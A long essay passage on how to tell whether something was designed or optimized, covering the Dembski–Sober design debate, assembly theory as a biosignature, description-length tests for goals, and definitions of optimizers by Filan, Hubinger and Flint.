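We could calculate those figures only because we know that Caputo was a Democrat and had the opportunity to interfere. If he had secretly favoured the Republicans, the hypothesis that he rigged the ballots would have predicted almost the opposite record. Fitelson and colleagues therefore ask what a designer of living things would have made. Hume's infant god and a flawless engineer would presumably make different eyes, and a designer with no interest in animals would make none. Until we specify the designer's aims and abilities, we cannot say how probable the eye would be if it were designed.

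Dembski considers this demand misguided. Archaeologists recognize tools without knowing what they were for, and Sober himself grants that we needn't know exactly what a watchmaker had in mind. Dembski adds that designers invent things, and that nobody can assign a probability to Shakespeare's writing his sonnets. But archaeologists do know a good deal about the toolmakers, including that they had hands and could chip stone. And if the design hypothesis gives no probability to what we observe, we can't say that design would lead us to expect it.

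Dembski also imagines that aliens arrive who can build organisms atom by atom, and that they visited Earth at key moments in the history of life. Design would then become a better explanation although no biological fact had changed, so he asks why it shouldn't be a better explanation already. One answer is that facts about who was able to act are also evidence. If the farmer's neighbour learned that the farmer had been away all week, the neighbour would stop suspecting him, although the new hen was still third.

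Some of Dembski's critics think Sober's requirements are too strict. *Where the Design Argument Goes Wrong* argues that his limits on background assumptions would rule out sound everyday reasoning, and that biological design is testable and conflicts with the evidence. In *Intelligent Design, Testability, and Heuristics*, Lutz (2025) sides with Sober on testability, arguing that intelligent design is untestable, while creationism is either refuted or can be protected only by making it untestable too. Lutz's distinction seems better, since a design hypothesis can be wrong only if it assumes something about the designer, such as the designer's aims.

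Dembski's remaining argument is against selection. In the third part of the Metanexus essay, he claims that natural causes can pass on specified complexity, his term for improbable order that fits an independent pattern, but can't create it. He says explaining such order by a natural cause is like explaining a pencil by a pencil-making machine, which needs explaining just as much. But the 20 coins end up all heads from any starting arrangement, so that arrangement doesn't have to be special. Dembski could reply that the rule of keeping heads is special. In nature, the corresponding rule is that animals that see better tend to leave more young, which doesn't require a designer.

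He concedes that an inference to design goes wrong if it overlooks a crucial chance hypothesis, which for him includes undirected natural processes. Paley seems to have made this mistake.

### What babies expect

People seem to associate order with agents from infancy. *Early understandings of the link between agents and order* (George Newman, Frank Keil, Valerie Kuhlmeier and Karen Wynn, 2010) reports three experiments in which infants saw an object move behind a screen that hid some blocks, and then saw that the blocks had gone from messy to neat or from neat to messy. Infants generally look longer at things they don't expect, and by 12 months they looked longer when an ordinary ball seemed to have tidied the blocks than when it seemed to have scattered them. They didn't show the same surprise when the ball had a face and behaved like an agent. The researchers concluded that infants expect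 agents to be able to create order and inanimate objects to create only disorder.

*Young children integrate current observations, priors and agent information* describes a related finding that infants who saw a non-random selection of items expected that a person, not a mechanical claw, had picked them. In the paper's own experiment, which used non-human agents, the pupils of 18-month-olds didn't respond differently to expected and unexpected choices. One explanation the paper offers is that infants don't attribute preferences to such agents.

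The infants' rule works well for blocks on a nursery floor. It fails for salt water, which dries into tiny cubes without anyone arranging them. Salt crystals would be extremely improbable if their ions settled at random, but the forces between the ions make a regular grid almost inevitable. The rule also fails for an eye, if selection produced it. Paley's first premise handles the salt better, because it concerns parts that work together for a purpose, and a grid of ions has no evident purpose. It doesn't help with the eye, whose parts do work together for a purpose.

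### Looking for selection without a goal

Paley and Dembski both need to identify a purpose or pattern that the object fits. The chemist Leroy Cronin, the physicist Sara Walker and their colleagues developed assembly theory to try to detect selection without identifying either. An object's *assembly index* is the smallest number of joining steps that could build it from its basic parts, if anything made along the way can be reused. We can build the word BANANA from letters in four steps by joining B to A, joining N to A, joining BA to NA, and adding NA again. A six-letter word with no repeated letters would take five.

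The other quantity is the number of identical copies. *Assembly Spaces* (Siebert, Chowdhury and colleagues, 2026) combines the two in the formula A = Σ eᵃn/N, summed over every type of object with more than one copy, where a is the type's assembly index, n is its number of copies and N is the total number of objects. Each additional assembly step therefore multiplies a type's contribution by about 2.7.

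One complicated molecule proves little, because it had to have some structure, just as the dart had to land somewhere. But if thousands of identical molecules turn up, the first marks a target that the others hit, as the chalk square did for the dart. Physical laws can also produce vast numbers of copies, as they do in salt, so the theory also requires that the molecule take so many steps to make that unguided chemistry couldn't produce it in quantity.

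Marshall, Mathis and colleagues (2021), in *Identifying molecules as biosignatures with assembly theory and mass spectrometry*, estimated that number for molecules, using chemical bonds as the basic parts. As a molecule grows, there are more options for the next step. With l² equally likely options at step l, a particular 15-step path would have a chance of 1/(15!)², or about 1 in 10²⁴. In their simulations of three million branching trees, some options were far more probable than others, and the number of options grew as fast as l³. The probability of the most likely path fell to about 1 in 10²³, or roughly one molecule in a mole, after 15 to 20 steps.

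They then found that they could measure the index with a mass spectrometer, which breaks molecules up and records the fragments as peaks. In a test on more than 100 known molecules, the number of peaks had a correlation of 0.89 with the calculated index. When they tested mixtures, including meteorite material and samples whose origin they didn't know, only those from living things or technology contained molecules with an index above 15. The instrument needs about 10,000 identical copies of a molecule to detect it. *The Physics of Causation* (2026) later replaced the threshold of 15 with one that depends on the size of the system and is about 13 for millimolar samples.

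The test can easily miss life, because living things also make simple molecules. Both its defenders and their critics are more concerned with false positives.

In 2024, the mineralogist Robert Hazen and colleagues calculated assembly indices for heteropolyanions, molecule-like clusters that form in water and can become part of mineral crystals. *Molecular assembly indices of mineral heteropolyanions* reports values as high as 21, for clusters in the rare minerals ewingite and ilmajokite, and concludes that an index of 15 or more isn't an unambiguous sign of life. Walker and colleagues replied in *Experimentally measured assembly indices are required to determine the threshold for life* that these indices were calculated rather than measured, that the threshold applied to covalently bonded molecules, and that objects should be compared only within the same class. In *Reply to ‘Experimental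 measurement of assembly indices are required’*, Hazen's group answered that the clusters occur in water as separate units in large numbers, as assembly theory requires, and that they had used the theory's own calculator.

The two sides hadn't settled this by mid-2026. Siebert and colleagues describe the challenge as one about unit cells, the repeating blocks of a crystal, and object that nobody can measure the index or copy number of a single cell. That doesn't answer Hazen's group, who had said explicitly that they weren't considering crystal lattices. Siebert and colleagues also say it is an open question whether one threshold holds for all materials. If each material needs its own, researchers will have to find it by comparing samples of known origin, which would seriously limit a method meant for unfamiliar kinds of life. *Metrology of Complexity* (2026) likewise treats minerals as a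 frontier and says the dispute should be settled by what can be tested. *Proto-Biosignatures and Planetary Geochemical Metabolism* argues that even a complex molecule means little without its geological context.

A second group of critics says that the index adds nothing to existing measures of compression. *Assembly Theory is an approximation to algorithmic complexity based on LZ compression* (2024) argues that counting reusable pieces is a form of Lempel–Ziv compression, the family of methods behind ZIP files. *Assembly Theory Reduced to Shannon Entropy and Rendered Redundant* (2024) adds that there is no evidence selection favours this index over other ways of counting repetition. It also says that the critics had matched and improved on the index's results at telling organic from inorganic compounds.

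Siebert and colleagues reply that the index counts physical steps and that chemists can estimate it from a spectrum without knowing a molecule's structure. When an exact calculation would take too long, however, they estimate the index with formal grammars, which are sets of rules that rebuild an object from reusable pieces. The critics had already described the index as grammar-based compression, so the two sides agree about much of the mathematics.

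*Molecular assembly as a universal biosignature measurable by mass spectrometry* (Rutter, Sharma and colleagues, 2026), the latest defence of the index, trains a machine-learning model to infer it from the simpler kind of spectrum that missions to Titan and Europa are expected to collect. The paper also compares the index with two older complexity scores across 32,603 molecules. The index grows roughly as the number of bonds to the power 0.74, more slowly than the other two scores, whose exponents are 0.96 and 1.46. Neither of those scores is a Lempel–Ziv method, so the comparison doesn't answer the second group of critics. Being able to measure the index on another moon would be useful, but it wouldn't show that selection can be detected by this particular measure of repetition.

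Finding many copies of an object with a high index also doesn't show whether selection or design produced it, or for what purpose. Marshall and colleagues use the example of Taxol, which takes about 30 steps. The index is the same whether the Taxol comes from a yew tree, where it may protect the tree against fungi, or from a factory that makes it to treat cancer.

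## Shorter description as a test of having been optimized

The assembly index counts the steps needed to build an object, regardless of its purpose. Wentworth's compression test does depend on purpose, because an object counts as optimized for X only if its shortest known description contains the instruction to optimize for X.

Statisticians already choose between models by comparing the lengths of descriptions. Cosma Shalizi's notes on the method, *The Minimum Description Length Principle (MDL)*, explain its older form, which has two parts. One part states a hypothesis and the other states the data with the help of that hypothesis:

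description length = L(hypothesis) + L(data given hypothesis)

L is a number of bits. If the hypothesis assigns the data a probability, the second part is minus the base-2 logarithm of that probability, because the most efficient code gives probable messages short codewords. Morse code similarly uses a single dot for E and four symbols for Q.

If the coin that landed heads 66 times in 100 tosses is fair, listing the results takes 100 bits. If it lands heads 66% of the time, listing them takes only 92.5, but we also have to state the 66%. There are 101 whole percentages to choose from, so that takes 6.7 bits and brings the total to 99.2. The saving is less than one bit, although a fair coin would rarely land heads this often. Rounding the bias to the nearest ten percent, 70%, fits the data slightly worse but takes only 3.5 bits to state, so the total drops to 96.5.

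We can translate these lengths into Bayesian terms by halving a hypothesis's prior probability for every bit needed to state it. A hypothesis whose description is 3.5 bits shorter than its rival's is then about 11 times as probable.

### The driftwood in numbers

Wentworth treats a description as a computer program. He conjectures that one of the shortest programs for describing the driftwood would call a routine such as "minimize" or "solve" to make the pieces fit into a sphere. He gives no figures, but made-up ones can show how to measure a description's length.

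Suppose the pile has 30 joints with two faces each, and describing the shape of a face takes 40 bits. Listing all 60 faces takes 2,400 bits. If the pieces fit together, each face determines its partner, so we can list only 30 and save 1,200 bits. Stating the goal of fitting into a sphere takes 300 bits, and recording the small gaps in the joints takes 150, at 5 bits per joint. That leaves a saving of 750 bits, which Yudkowsky would call an "epistemic profit".

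Each joint therefore saves 35 bits, so stating the goal shortens the overall description once there are nine joints. If the tide carries off half the pieces at random, only about a quarter of the joints keep both their pieces. The seven remaining joints save 245 bits, which is less than it takes to state the goal of forming a sphere. But a simpler goal, that the pieces fit each other, might take only 100 bits to state, for a net saving of 145. The walker should then conclude that something had shaped the pieces to fit, but leave open whether they once formed a sphere.

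Another explanation is that a single ball of wood dried out and split. The two sides of a crack match because they used to be joined, so this explanation saves the same 1,200 bits without assuming that anything optimized the joints. If stating it takes 200 bits and describing the gaps again takes 150, it saves 850 bits overall, 100 more than the puzzle explanation.

The walker can decide between them by looking at the grain. In a ball that split, the grain should run across each joint from one piece to the next. If describing the grain at a face takes 15 bits, a continuous grain makes the split-ball description another 450 bits shorter compared with that of a puzzle carved from separate pieces. Oak meeting pine at every joint rules out a split ball. Even a continuous grain wouldn't be conclusive, because someone could have sawn a puzzle out of one block. Saw marks or interlocking tabs would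 then favour the puzzle again. And if the ball did split, someone may still have turned it on a lathe beforehand, in which case its roundness was optimized even though its joints weren't.

The test covers only the explanations a person has thought of, so a walker who has never seen wood split could apply it correctly and still get the wrong answer.

### Goals that explain nothing

Wentworth agrees with the objection people sometimes raise that everything is optimal for whatever it does, but considers it irrelevant because describing something this way doesn't make the description shorter. For example, a heap of driftwood is perfectly optimized for lying exactly as it lies, but stating that goal means listing all 2,400 bits of the heap and adding the words "optimized for".

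Altair makes the same point with probabilities in *Draft: Detecting optimization*, using a coin that lands heads 20 times in a row. Suppose one coin in 10,000 always lands heads and the rest are fair. A fair coin has a 1 in 1,048,576 chance of giving 20 heads in a row, so after seeing them we should think the coin is about 105 times as likely to be one that always lands heads as to be a fair one.

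Now suppose the 20 tosses give a jumble of heads and tails. There are 1,048,576 possible sequences, so if we split the same 1 in 10,000 prior equally among coins rigged to produce each one, each coin has a prior of about 1 in 10 billion. The coin rigged for this jumble makes it 1,048,576 times as likely as a fair coin does, but that only cancels the division of the prior. The odds against a rigged coin are still about 10,000 to 1.

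Altair notes that a sequence can look jumbled and still have a short description, as it would if the heads and tails followed the binary digits of pi. He also gives a reason to expect real goals to be fairly short. If an optimizer stores its goal inside itself, the goal has to take up less room than the whole world, since the optimizer is only part of that world.

He suggests detecting optimization by looking for states with short descriptions. This test would include things that weren't optimized, such as a salt crystal, which also has a short description. Wentworth's version is stricter because it requires the short description to include optimizing for something.

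*Measuring Goal-Directedness* blocks trivial goals in another way, using a measure that can leave a system's own actions out of the goals it considers. If those actions were included and the range of goals was wide enough, every system that never acts at random would get the highest possible score. The paper mentions penalizing complicated goals as an alternative. Restricting the goals is simpler than counting bits, but someone has to choose which outcomes to include, and a system that strongly pursues something nobody thought to measure can get a misleadingly low score.

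### When a mechanical description is better

A description of a system's goal can be short and still be unnecessary. Yudkowsky's example in *Measuring Optimization Power* is a coin that always lands heads. We don't need to say the coin wants to land heads, because "it always lands heads" already predicts every toss. He thinks a goal describes a system better when we can disturb the system so much that its individual steps become unpredictable, but we can still predict a narrow final outcome.

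Suppose a cat crosses a kitchen to its dish every evening. If nobody moves the furniture, the cat takes the same route each time, and "it follows this route" describes its behavior as well as "it goes to its dish". If someone rearranges the furniture every evening, the cat has to keep finding new routes, and we may not be able to predict them. If the kitchen has 256 floor tiles, knowing that the cat will end up at the dish still saves 8 bits an evening in describing where it ends up. After 100 evenings that is 800 bits, far more than it takes to state the goal.

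Yudkowsky adds that this depends on the observer. A mind powerful enough to model a human brain as moving parts might not need to mention the person's goals. Wentworth answers such arguments by pointing out that gases still have temperatures even if we can calculate the motion of every molecule. That is a good reason to think the cat's goal is real, but the test still has a problem. A complete description of the cat's brain might take trillions of bits, so over 100 evenings the description that uses the goal is much shorter. But the brain description would also predict the cat's routes, and over a long enough record this could save more bits than the brain description takes. The cat would then stop counting as goal-directed merely because we had watched it for longer. We could avoid this by describing only where the cat ends up, but then the result depends on which facts we choose to describe.

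A description that states a goal is sometimes about as long as one that doesn't. A soap film on a bent wire loop settles into a shape whose area no small change can reduce. "Minimize the area" is much shorter than a list of the film's points, but so is a rule for how the film curves at each point, which doesn't refer to minimizing. The test is therefore inconclusive about whether the film was optimized.

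### Agents and devices

*Agents and Devices* (Orseau, McGill and Legg, 2018) turns the choice between explaining a system by its goals and by its mechanism into a calculation. It starts from two of the philosopher Daniel Dennett's ways of explaining a system. One predicts the system's behaviour from physics, and the other treats it as a rational agent with beliefs and desires. Physics is better for a falling stone, because wanting to reach the ground doesn't explain why the stone follows a parabola. A thermostat is a borderline case, because the mechanism "heat when it is too cold" and the goal "keep the room near the set temperature" are about equally simple.

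The go-playing program AlphaGo has a shorter description in terms of its goal than in terms of its mechanism, even though the part that proposes moves only reacts to the position on the board. A mechanical description would consist mostly of a huge list of numbers, while "it wants to win at go" is very short.

In the paper's terms, a *device* is a rule that turns inputs into outputs, and an *agent* is a system described by what it tries to achieve. If the two are equally probable beforehand, Bayes' rule gives

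Pr(agent given behaviour) = A / (A + D)

where A is the average probability of the behaviour across all the agents considered, and D is the same average across the devices.

Orseau and colleagues tested this on a triangle moving around a grid with walls and four coloured balloons. A device's next move depends on its last move and the kind of cell in front of it. These have 24 combinations, which allow more than 10¹⁴ rules. An agent takes a shortest route to one of the balloons, with an unknown chance of a wrong move at each step. The lengths below are the paper's results converted to bits.

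| What the triangle did | Device description | Agent description |
|---|---|---|
| Ran in circles for 25 steps | 26 | 54 |
| Went straight to a balloon | 26 | 16 |
| Reached a balloon in 66 steps instead of 36 | 121 | 104 |
| Turned whenever it met a wall | 29 | 66 |
| Headed for one balloon, then another | 93 | 44 |
| Moved at random for 100 steps | 204 | 208 |

Something that goes straight to a balloon is about 940 times as likely to be an agent as a device. An agent is still the more likely explanation for the slow route, because that balloon was hard to reach.

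Whether the triangle that changed direction is better described as an agent or a device depends on whether agents can change their goals. The agent description takes 44 bits if they can, with a probability that falls over time. If the goal is fixed, the agent description takes 133 bits, and the device description is shorter.

Two of the other results show less than they seem to. The paper says that the triangle that turned at walls seems to lose its agency when compared with a simple reactive rule, though one might be tempted to describe it as wanting to avoid walls. But the only goals in the experiment were the four balloons, so the calculation never tested a desire to avoid walls. For the random walk, the method gives a 92% probability of a device, which means only that the device description was the less bad of the two. Listing 100 random choices among four directions takes exactly 200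 bits, which is shorter than either description.

### Language and background knowledge

The grid allowed only a few simple kinds of device. If we allow every possible program, a device can contain a planning routine and a goal, and so behave exactly like an agent. Its description is longer than the agent's only by the length of the routine, so the agent description can't be shorter by more than that fixed amount, however long we watch.

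Orseau and colleagues consider also penalizing programs that take a long time to run. This would penalize planning in devices but not in agents, so everything may look like an agent. As an example of a correction, they suggest doubling the penalty for each bit of an agent's goal. A different penalty would move the line between agents and devices, and the paper doesn't establish which penalty is right.

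The choice of language also affects the driftwood example. Description lengths in two general-purpose programming languages can differ by at most the length of a translator between them, but translators can be long. If stating the sphere goal took 800 more bits in another language, and the plain list stayed the same length, the saving of 750 bits would become a loss of 50. With 300 joints instead of 30, the joints would contribute 10,500 bits and the extra 800 would hardly matter. So the choice of language matters most when there is little evidence.

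Shalizi isn't fully convinced by the method, partly because someone has to choose a code for the models. He also says it isn't clear that the method does much better in practice than other ways of penalizing complicated models. Newer one-part versions are meant to let the data determine the code.

Background knowledge matters at least as much. To someone who already has one copy of a book of random numbers, a second copy does look optimized, because a printer made it match the first. Similarly, a key with five cuts, each at one of ten depths, is one of 100,000 possible keys, so describing it takes 16.6 bits. The depths look arbitrary by themselves, but someone who has the lock can predict all of them from the description "cut to open this lock".

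So we need some background knowledge to see what a key was optimized for, but we can also assume too much. If the background includes a complete plan of the driftwood pile, the pile needs almost no further description, and no goal can make that description noticeably shorter. Wentworth's standard, agreement with human judgments, seems sensible for driftwood, but a test designed to match our instincts couldn't correct someone who mistook salt crystals for something made by a person.

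Even after we fix the language and the background knowledge, no program can find the shortest description of every object. If one could, we could write a short program that used it to search for a string whose shortest description is longer than a million bits, and then printed that string. The short program would then describe the string in far fewer than a million bits, which is a contradiction. We can prove that an object has a short description by writing one down, but we usually can't prove that it is the shortest.

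### Imperfect optimization

Few things are optimized perfectly. Someone carving a puzzle might stop once the gaps are under a millimetre, an approach called *satisficing*. Wentworth thinks this is probably the right model for the driftwood. He treats satisficing as a special case of maximizing, in which every result that is good enough gets the same top score. Countless puzzles would fit equally well and share that score, so we still have to list one face of each joint, and the sphere saves only half of the 2,400 bits.

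Describing behavior by its goal saves fewer bits when the goal is easier to meet. An experiment in *Measuring Goal-Directedness* enlarged the target in a small grid world from one square to as many as four. This lowered the goal-directedness score of a player who pursued the target perfectly, because more ways of playing would have done well.

For optimizers that sometimes fall short, we need to know how probable each kind of mistake is. A common model makes probability grow exponentially with utility:

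P(x) = B(x) × 2^(βu(x)) / Z

B(x) is the baseline probability of outcome x, u(x) is its utility, β measures how reliably the optimizer achieves high utility, and Z makes the probabilities add up to 1. When β is 0, the probabilities equal the baseline. As β grows, nearly all the probability moves to the outcomes with the highest utility.

The traveller's utilities were 0 for Amsterdam, 3/4 for Bangkok and 1 for Cardiff. If the cities are equally likely on the baseline and β is 4, the goal changes their probabilities to 4%, 32% and 64%. Suppose the traveller then goes to Cardiff six times, Bangkok three times and Amsterdam once. Listing these trips takes 15.8 bits using the baseline probabilities and 13.4 using the goal's, a saving of 2.4 bits. But there are six ways to rank three cities, so stating the ranking alone takes 2.6 bits, which is more than the saving. Ten trips are therefore too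 few to show that the traveller has a goal, but 100 trips in the same proportions would save 24 bits.

When there is no reason to favour any option in advance, the exponential form is the most random behaviour possible for a given expected utility, so using it assumes nothing about the optimizer except how well it does. *Measuring Goal-Directedness* applies it to a mouse that can run left or right to find cheese. If the mouse runs towards the cheese 80% of the time, knowing its goal shortens the description of each choice by 0.28 bits on average, compared with a full bit if it always does. A mouse that runs away from the cheese 80% of the time also scores 0.28, because its behaviour is just as predictable. The paper suggests giving the second mouse's score a minus sign if we want to tell the two apart.

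Orseau and colleagues use a cruder model, in which all wrong moves are equally likely. The exponential model makes serious mistakes rarer than minor ones, which seems more realistic for a traveller who knows the cities. It may suit a woodcarver less well, since a slipping chisel can ruin a joint as easily as scratch it.

### Utility as description length

The exponential form also links goals to descriptions more directly. In the 2021 post *Utility Maximization = Description Length Minimization*, Wentworth shows that maximizing expected utility is the same as making the world easy to describe in a suitable code. In one of his examples, the code is designed for a world that probably contains a house. A pile of lumber takes many bits to describe in this code and a finished house takes few, so building the house shortens the description.

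To find the right code for a utility function u, we turn utilities into probabilities:

M(x) = 2^(u(x)) / Z

Z is again the sum that makes the probabilities add up to 1. The best code for M uses −log₂ M(x) bits for outcome x, which equals log₂ Z − u(x). Averaging over the possible results of an action gives

expected description length = log₂ Z − expected utility

Z is the same for every action, so the action with the highest expected utility also gives the shortest expected description. The argument also works in reverse, since any code defines a utility function u(x) = log₂ M(x).

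If we multiply the traveller's utilities by 4, they become 0, 3 and 4. Amsterdam then takes 4.64 bits to describe, Bangkok 1.64 and Cardiff 0.64. A guaranteed trip to Bangkok takes 1.64 bits, and a coin toss between Cardiff and Amsterdam takes 2.64 on average, so the trip the traveller prefers has the shorter description.

Wentworth splits the expected length into the uncertainty of the outcome and the distance between the action's probabilities and M, measured by the Kullback–Leibler divergence. The distance is 1.64 bits for both of the traveller's options. The coin toss has a longer expected length only because its outcome is uncertain, which adds one bit. When the uncertainty is the same for every action, optimizing means making the world look as much like M as possible.

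The derivation assumes that Z is finite. If every extra paperclip adds one unit of utility and there is no limit on paperclips, the sum is infinite and M doesn't exist as an ordinary probability distribution. Wentworth ignores the infinite part, which is the same for every outcome, and compares only the differences in length.

The number of bits depends on the scale of the utilities, so it doesn't measure how much optimization has taken place. The two trips differ by one bit here, but by a quarter of a bit with the original numbers. The example does show why MacDermott and Gietelink Oldenziel call it seductive to think about optimization in terms of information.

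The equivalence doesn't test for optimization either, because we choose the code to suit the goal and don't count the bits needed to state it. Any heap of driftwood has a very short description in a code designed for that heap. To rule this out, we have to add the bits needed to state M, which gives us the two-part description again.

### The objection to "as if" accounts

In a comment on Wentworth's 2025 essay, the user aysja objected to this whole approach. She agrees that there is something real about things that look optimized, but doubts that describing them as if they had goals can explain it. Wentworth lists which concrete features make something look optimized as one question among several, while aysja thinks it is more like the whole problem.

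She also objects to theories of intelligence that involve considering every possible world, which nothing real can do. Wentworth's supporters might treat such theories as ideals that real minds approximate. In aysja's view, intelligence is about finding and using helpful abstractions, and limited resources make this necessary. A theory of intelligence therefore shouldn't start by assuming unlimited resources, because that assumption removes the need for abstractions.

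One reader replied that he used to agree, but now thinks it is easy to make a search favour simple hypotheses, and that many ordinary methods do so by default. He suspects that deep learning, the method used to train large neural networks, approximates the ideal search through all programs. Another reader doubted that a trained network does anything similar when given a new problem. A third blamed the impossible theories on the assumptions that computation uses no resources and that an agent is sharply separated from its surroundings.

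These replies deal with limited resources but not with aysja's main question. She seems right there, because the length test can compare explanations of the driftwood only after the walker has noticed that the faces match.

Looking at structure could also help with systems that act. *Measuring Goal-Directedness* acknowledges that two nearly identical systems can get very different scores if one different choice at the start leads them into different surroundings. The paper suggests that working out a system's internal algorithm could avoid this, but describes studying behaviour as more practical for now.

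Experiments on behaviour can help show whether something was optimized for a purpose. *Discovering Agents* gives the example of a rock that happens to be the ideal size for reducing the flow of water through a pipe. "Optimized to block this pipe" might be a short description of its size, but the rock wouldn't grow if someone fitted a wider pipe. We can find that out without knowing anything about the rock's structure. But failing to adapt doesn't rule out optimization, since a piece of the driftwood puzzle wouldn't adapt to a larger gap even if someone had carved it to fit.

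## Things that have been optimized and things that optimize

Something can be a product of optimization without optimizing anything itself. Someone may have carved every piece of the driftwood puzzle to fit, but if a wave knocks the sphere apart, the pieces don't go back together. A cat is also a product of optimization, but it does some optimizing too, such as walking back to its dish when someone carries it away.

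A bottle cap is the usual example of something that has been optimized but does not optimize. Daniel Filan uses it in *Bottle Caps Aren't Optimisers* to argue against a natural definition of optimization. Under that definition, a system optimizes for a goal if the goal is achieved much better than it would be if the system were absent or acted randomly. Water would evaporate or spill from a bottle without a cap, so the definition implies that the cap optimizes for keeping the water in. Filan thinks this is wrong because the cap is just a rigid object, and the optimizer was whoever designed it. He credits the example to his fellow researcher Abram Demski.

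Yudkowsky's compression criterion would exclude the cap, because "a rigid object of this shape" is a simpler description than any goal. Filan isn't comfortable with that answer, because he thinks a system that optimizes imperfectly should still count even if we can easily predict its mistakes from its source code. He therefore adds his own liver as an example that is hard to describe. Without it he would die and earn nothing, and given how the rest of his body works, there is little else his liver could do that would make him much richer. But it seems wrong to say the liver is optimizing his bank balance. He later explained that he considers the liver an optimizer, because it helps keep the body stable, but not an optimizer of his income.

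One repair readers suggested was to call things like the cap *downstream* of an optimizer, meaning that an optimizer produced them. Filan replied that if we test for this by asking how well the goal would be met without the thing, the Earth's crust would count as downstream of something that optimizes the number of Holiday Inns. Another reader proposed tracing how the liver affects the bank balance. The liver does so only by keeping Filan healthy, so "health" describes its goal better than "money". This helps with the liver but not with the cap, which keeps the water in directly.

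### An optimizer with a stand-in

The definition also excludes some things that do optimize. In *Frankfurt-style counterexamples for definitions of optimization*, Filan imagines playing go and trying hard to win. Unknown to him, the go master Shin Jinseo is standing behind him, ready to take over if he plays very badly or vanishes. If Filan wins 60% of such games and Shin would win 99%, removing Filan would improve his side's chances. The definition therefore implies that he isn't optimizing to win, and if anything suggests that he is optimizing to lose.

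The tidying robot's score of 11 bits has the same problem. If a spare robot would otherwise have tidied the room, the score falls to 0, even though the first robot did the same work.

One reader answered that if Filan only wants his side to win, playing on instead of letting Shin take over is a failure to optimize for that goal. He may still be optimizing strongly for another goal, such as winning by himself or having fun. The reader would require goals to be simple, so that we can't invent one to fit any behaviour.

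But Filan doesn't know that Shin is there. The reader acknowledged this difficulty and gave a starker example. Alice loves paintings and regularly presses a button that destroys them, because she has excellent evidence that it creates them. If we judged only by the results, we would conclude that she wants to destroy paintings. To infer her goal correctly, we have to consider what the button would do in the other situations that fit her evidence, so we need to know something about her beliefs.

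### Looking for a search

In *Risks from Learned Optimization in Advanced Machine Learning Systems*, Hubinger, van Merwijk and colleagues (2019) distinguish a system's purpose, which is what it is optimized to do, from its goal, which is what it optimizes for. They call a system an *optimizer* if it searches internally through possible outputs, plans or strategies for ones that score well on an objective it explicitly represents. A bottle cap has a purpose but no goal, because it doesn't search for anything. The optimizer was the person who searched through possible ways of closing a bottle.

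A system's purpose can also differ from its goal. To a first approximation, natural selection favours whatever spreads an organism's genes. On this account, most organisms, including plants, follow rules that selection has already tested. People also make their own plans, and some plan not to have children.

This definition gives the right answer for the cap, but it is strict enough to exclude a thermostat, which steers the temperature of a room quite well without searching through anything. Hubinger and colleagues themselves say it is unclear whether search is necessary or sufficient for a system to have a coherent objective. The definition is also hard to apply without a way to recognize search from a system's behavior or its parts. Filan wanted a definition that would let people identify an optimizer from its mechanism without running it, but in a later review of his post he wrote that,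 as far as he knew, nobody had found one.

### Optimizing systems

Alex Flint takes the opposite approach in *The ground of optimization* (2020). He doesn't look for a part that does the optimizing. He considers the whole physical system, including whatever is changing and whatever is changing it, and asks where it tends to end up. An *optimizing system* has three features:

- It has a *basin of attraction*, a set of configurations from which it tends to move towards a target.
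- The target is a smaller set of configurations within the basin.
- The system still tends towards the same target set when something disturbs it along the way.

Flint's first example is a program that finds the square root of 2 by adjusting an estimate x to make (x² − 2)² smaller. At each step it subtracts 0.001 times the slope, 4x(x² − 2), so an estimate of 1 becomes 1.004 and then gradually rises to 1.414. If someone changes the estimate to 3 while the program is running, the next step lowers it to 2.916, and it still converges to 1.414.

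With Flint's step size, the program reaches √2 from numbers between 0 and about 15.9. From −1 it settles on −√2, and from 100 it overshoots by more at every step. The basin is therefore smaller than Flint takes it to be, since he includes every number the computer can store. This doesn't undermine his definition, because he says every basin has an edge.

Flint compares optimizing systems in several ways. *Robustness* is how many kinds of disturbance a system can recover from, and how large they can be. A self-driving car can still reach its destination if someone moves it to another street, but perhaps not if someone alters its computer's memory. *Retargetability* is whether a microscopic change can give the system a different target while leaving it an optimizing system. For example, changing a few memory cells can make a robot carry a vase to a different place. He also asks how far we can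 separate the part that optimizes from the part it acts on, which is easy for the robot and the vase but impossible for a tree.

| System | Basin | Target | What it recovers from | How to change the target |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ball in a valley | The ball anywhere in the valley | The ball at the bottom | Pushes that leave it in the valley | Reshape the valley |
| Tree in fertile soil | Any living tree, or a seed | A tree at its maximum size | Lost branches, or even a felled trunk | Change the genes in all its cells |
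| Capped bottle | Water in the bottle | Water in the bottle | Nothing that puts water outside | It has no smaller target to change |
| Room with a heater and thermostat | Any temperature from which the room can reach the setting | The set temperature, roughly | An open window, if the heater is strong enough | Turn the dial |

The capped bottle fails because its target is no smaller than its basin. A water molecule placed outside the bottle has no tendency to go back in. The ball passes only weakly, because a barrier would stop it and it would no longer roll if we turned it into a cube. If we add a robot whose goal is to get the ball to the bottom, the robot can lift it over the barrier. This makes the system more robust to barriers, but more tiny changes could now break it, such as damage to the robot's memory.

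The thermostat fits Flint's definition well, though it isn't one of his worked examples. It is also easy to retarget without touching the dial. One reader of his essay pointed out that we could tamper with the sensor. If the sensor reads three degrees too low, the room settles three degrees too warm.

*Frankfurt-style counterexamples for definitions of optimization* suggests that Flint's definition also handles the go player, though perhaps only when the opponent is weaker. With Shin ready to take over from Filan, the whole system is even more likely to win. Flint rejects the question of whether the liver is an optimizer, comparing it to asking whether the planet or the star is doing the orbiting. This is a good answer for a tree, but it seems too broad for a heated room, where we can replace the thermostat and watch the room settle at a different temperature.

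### Time and counting

A reader objected that the definition requires a process in time. Suppose a program must find the x that minimizes x² − 6x. It can calculate the slope, 2x − 6, set it to zero and get 3 in a single pass. Most people would call this optimization, but the program doesn't approach 3 gradually. If someone changes the 6 in the slope to an 8 halfway through, the program gets 4 and nothing corrects the mistake.

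Flint conceded that his definition doesn't match ordinary usage here. He pointed out that most practical methods work by repeated correction, and said he is interested in systems that keep heading for a target when something disturbs them. The reader replied that in such methods the correction often happens only within smaller subproblems, while the program combines the results in a fixed sequence.

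Another reader tried to include the one-pass program by treating its output register's initial value as the starting point. The register can start with any number and always ends up holding 3. But this would also include a program that writes 3 without solving anything. Requiring an internal search doesn't clearly help, because the one-pass program never compares candidates. It seems better to accept that Flint has defined one important kind of optimization and left out another.

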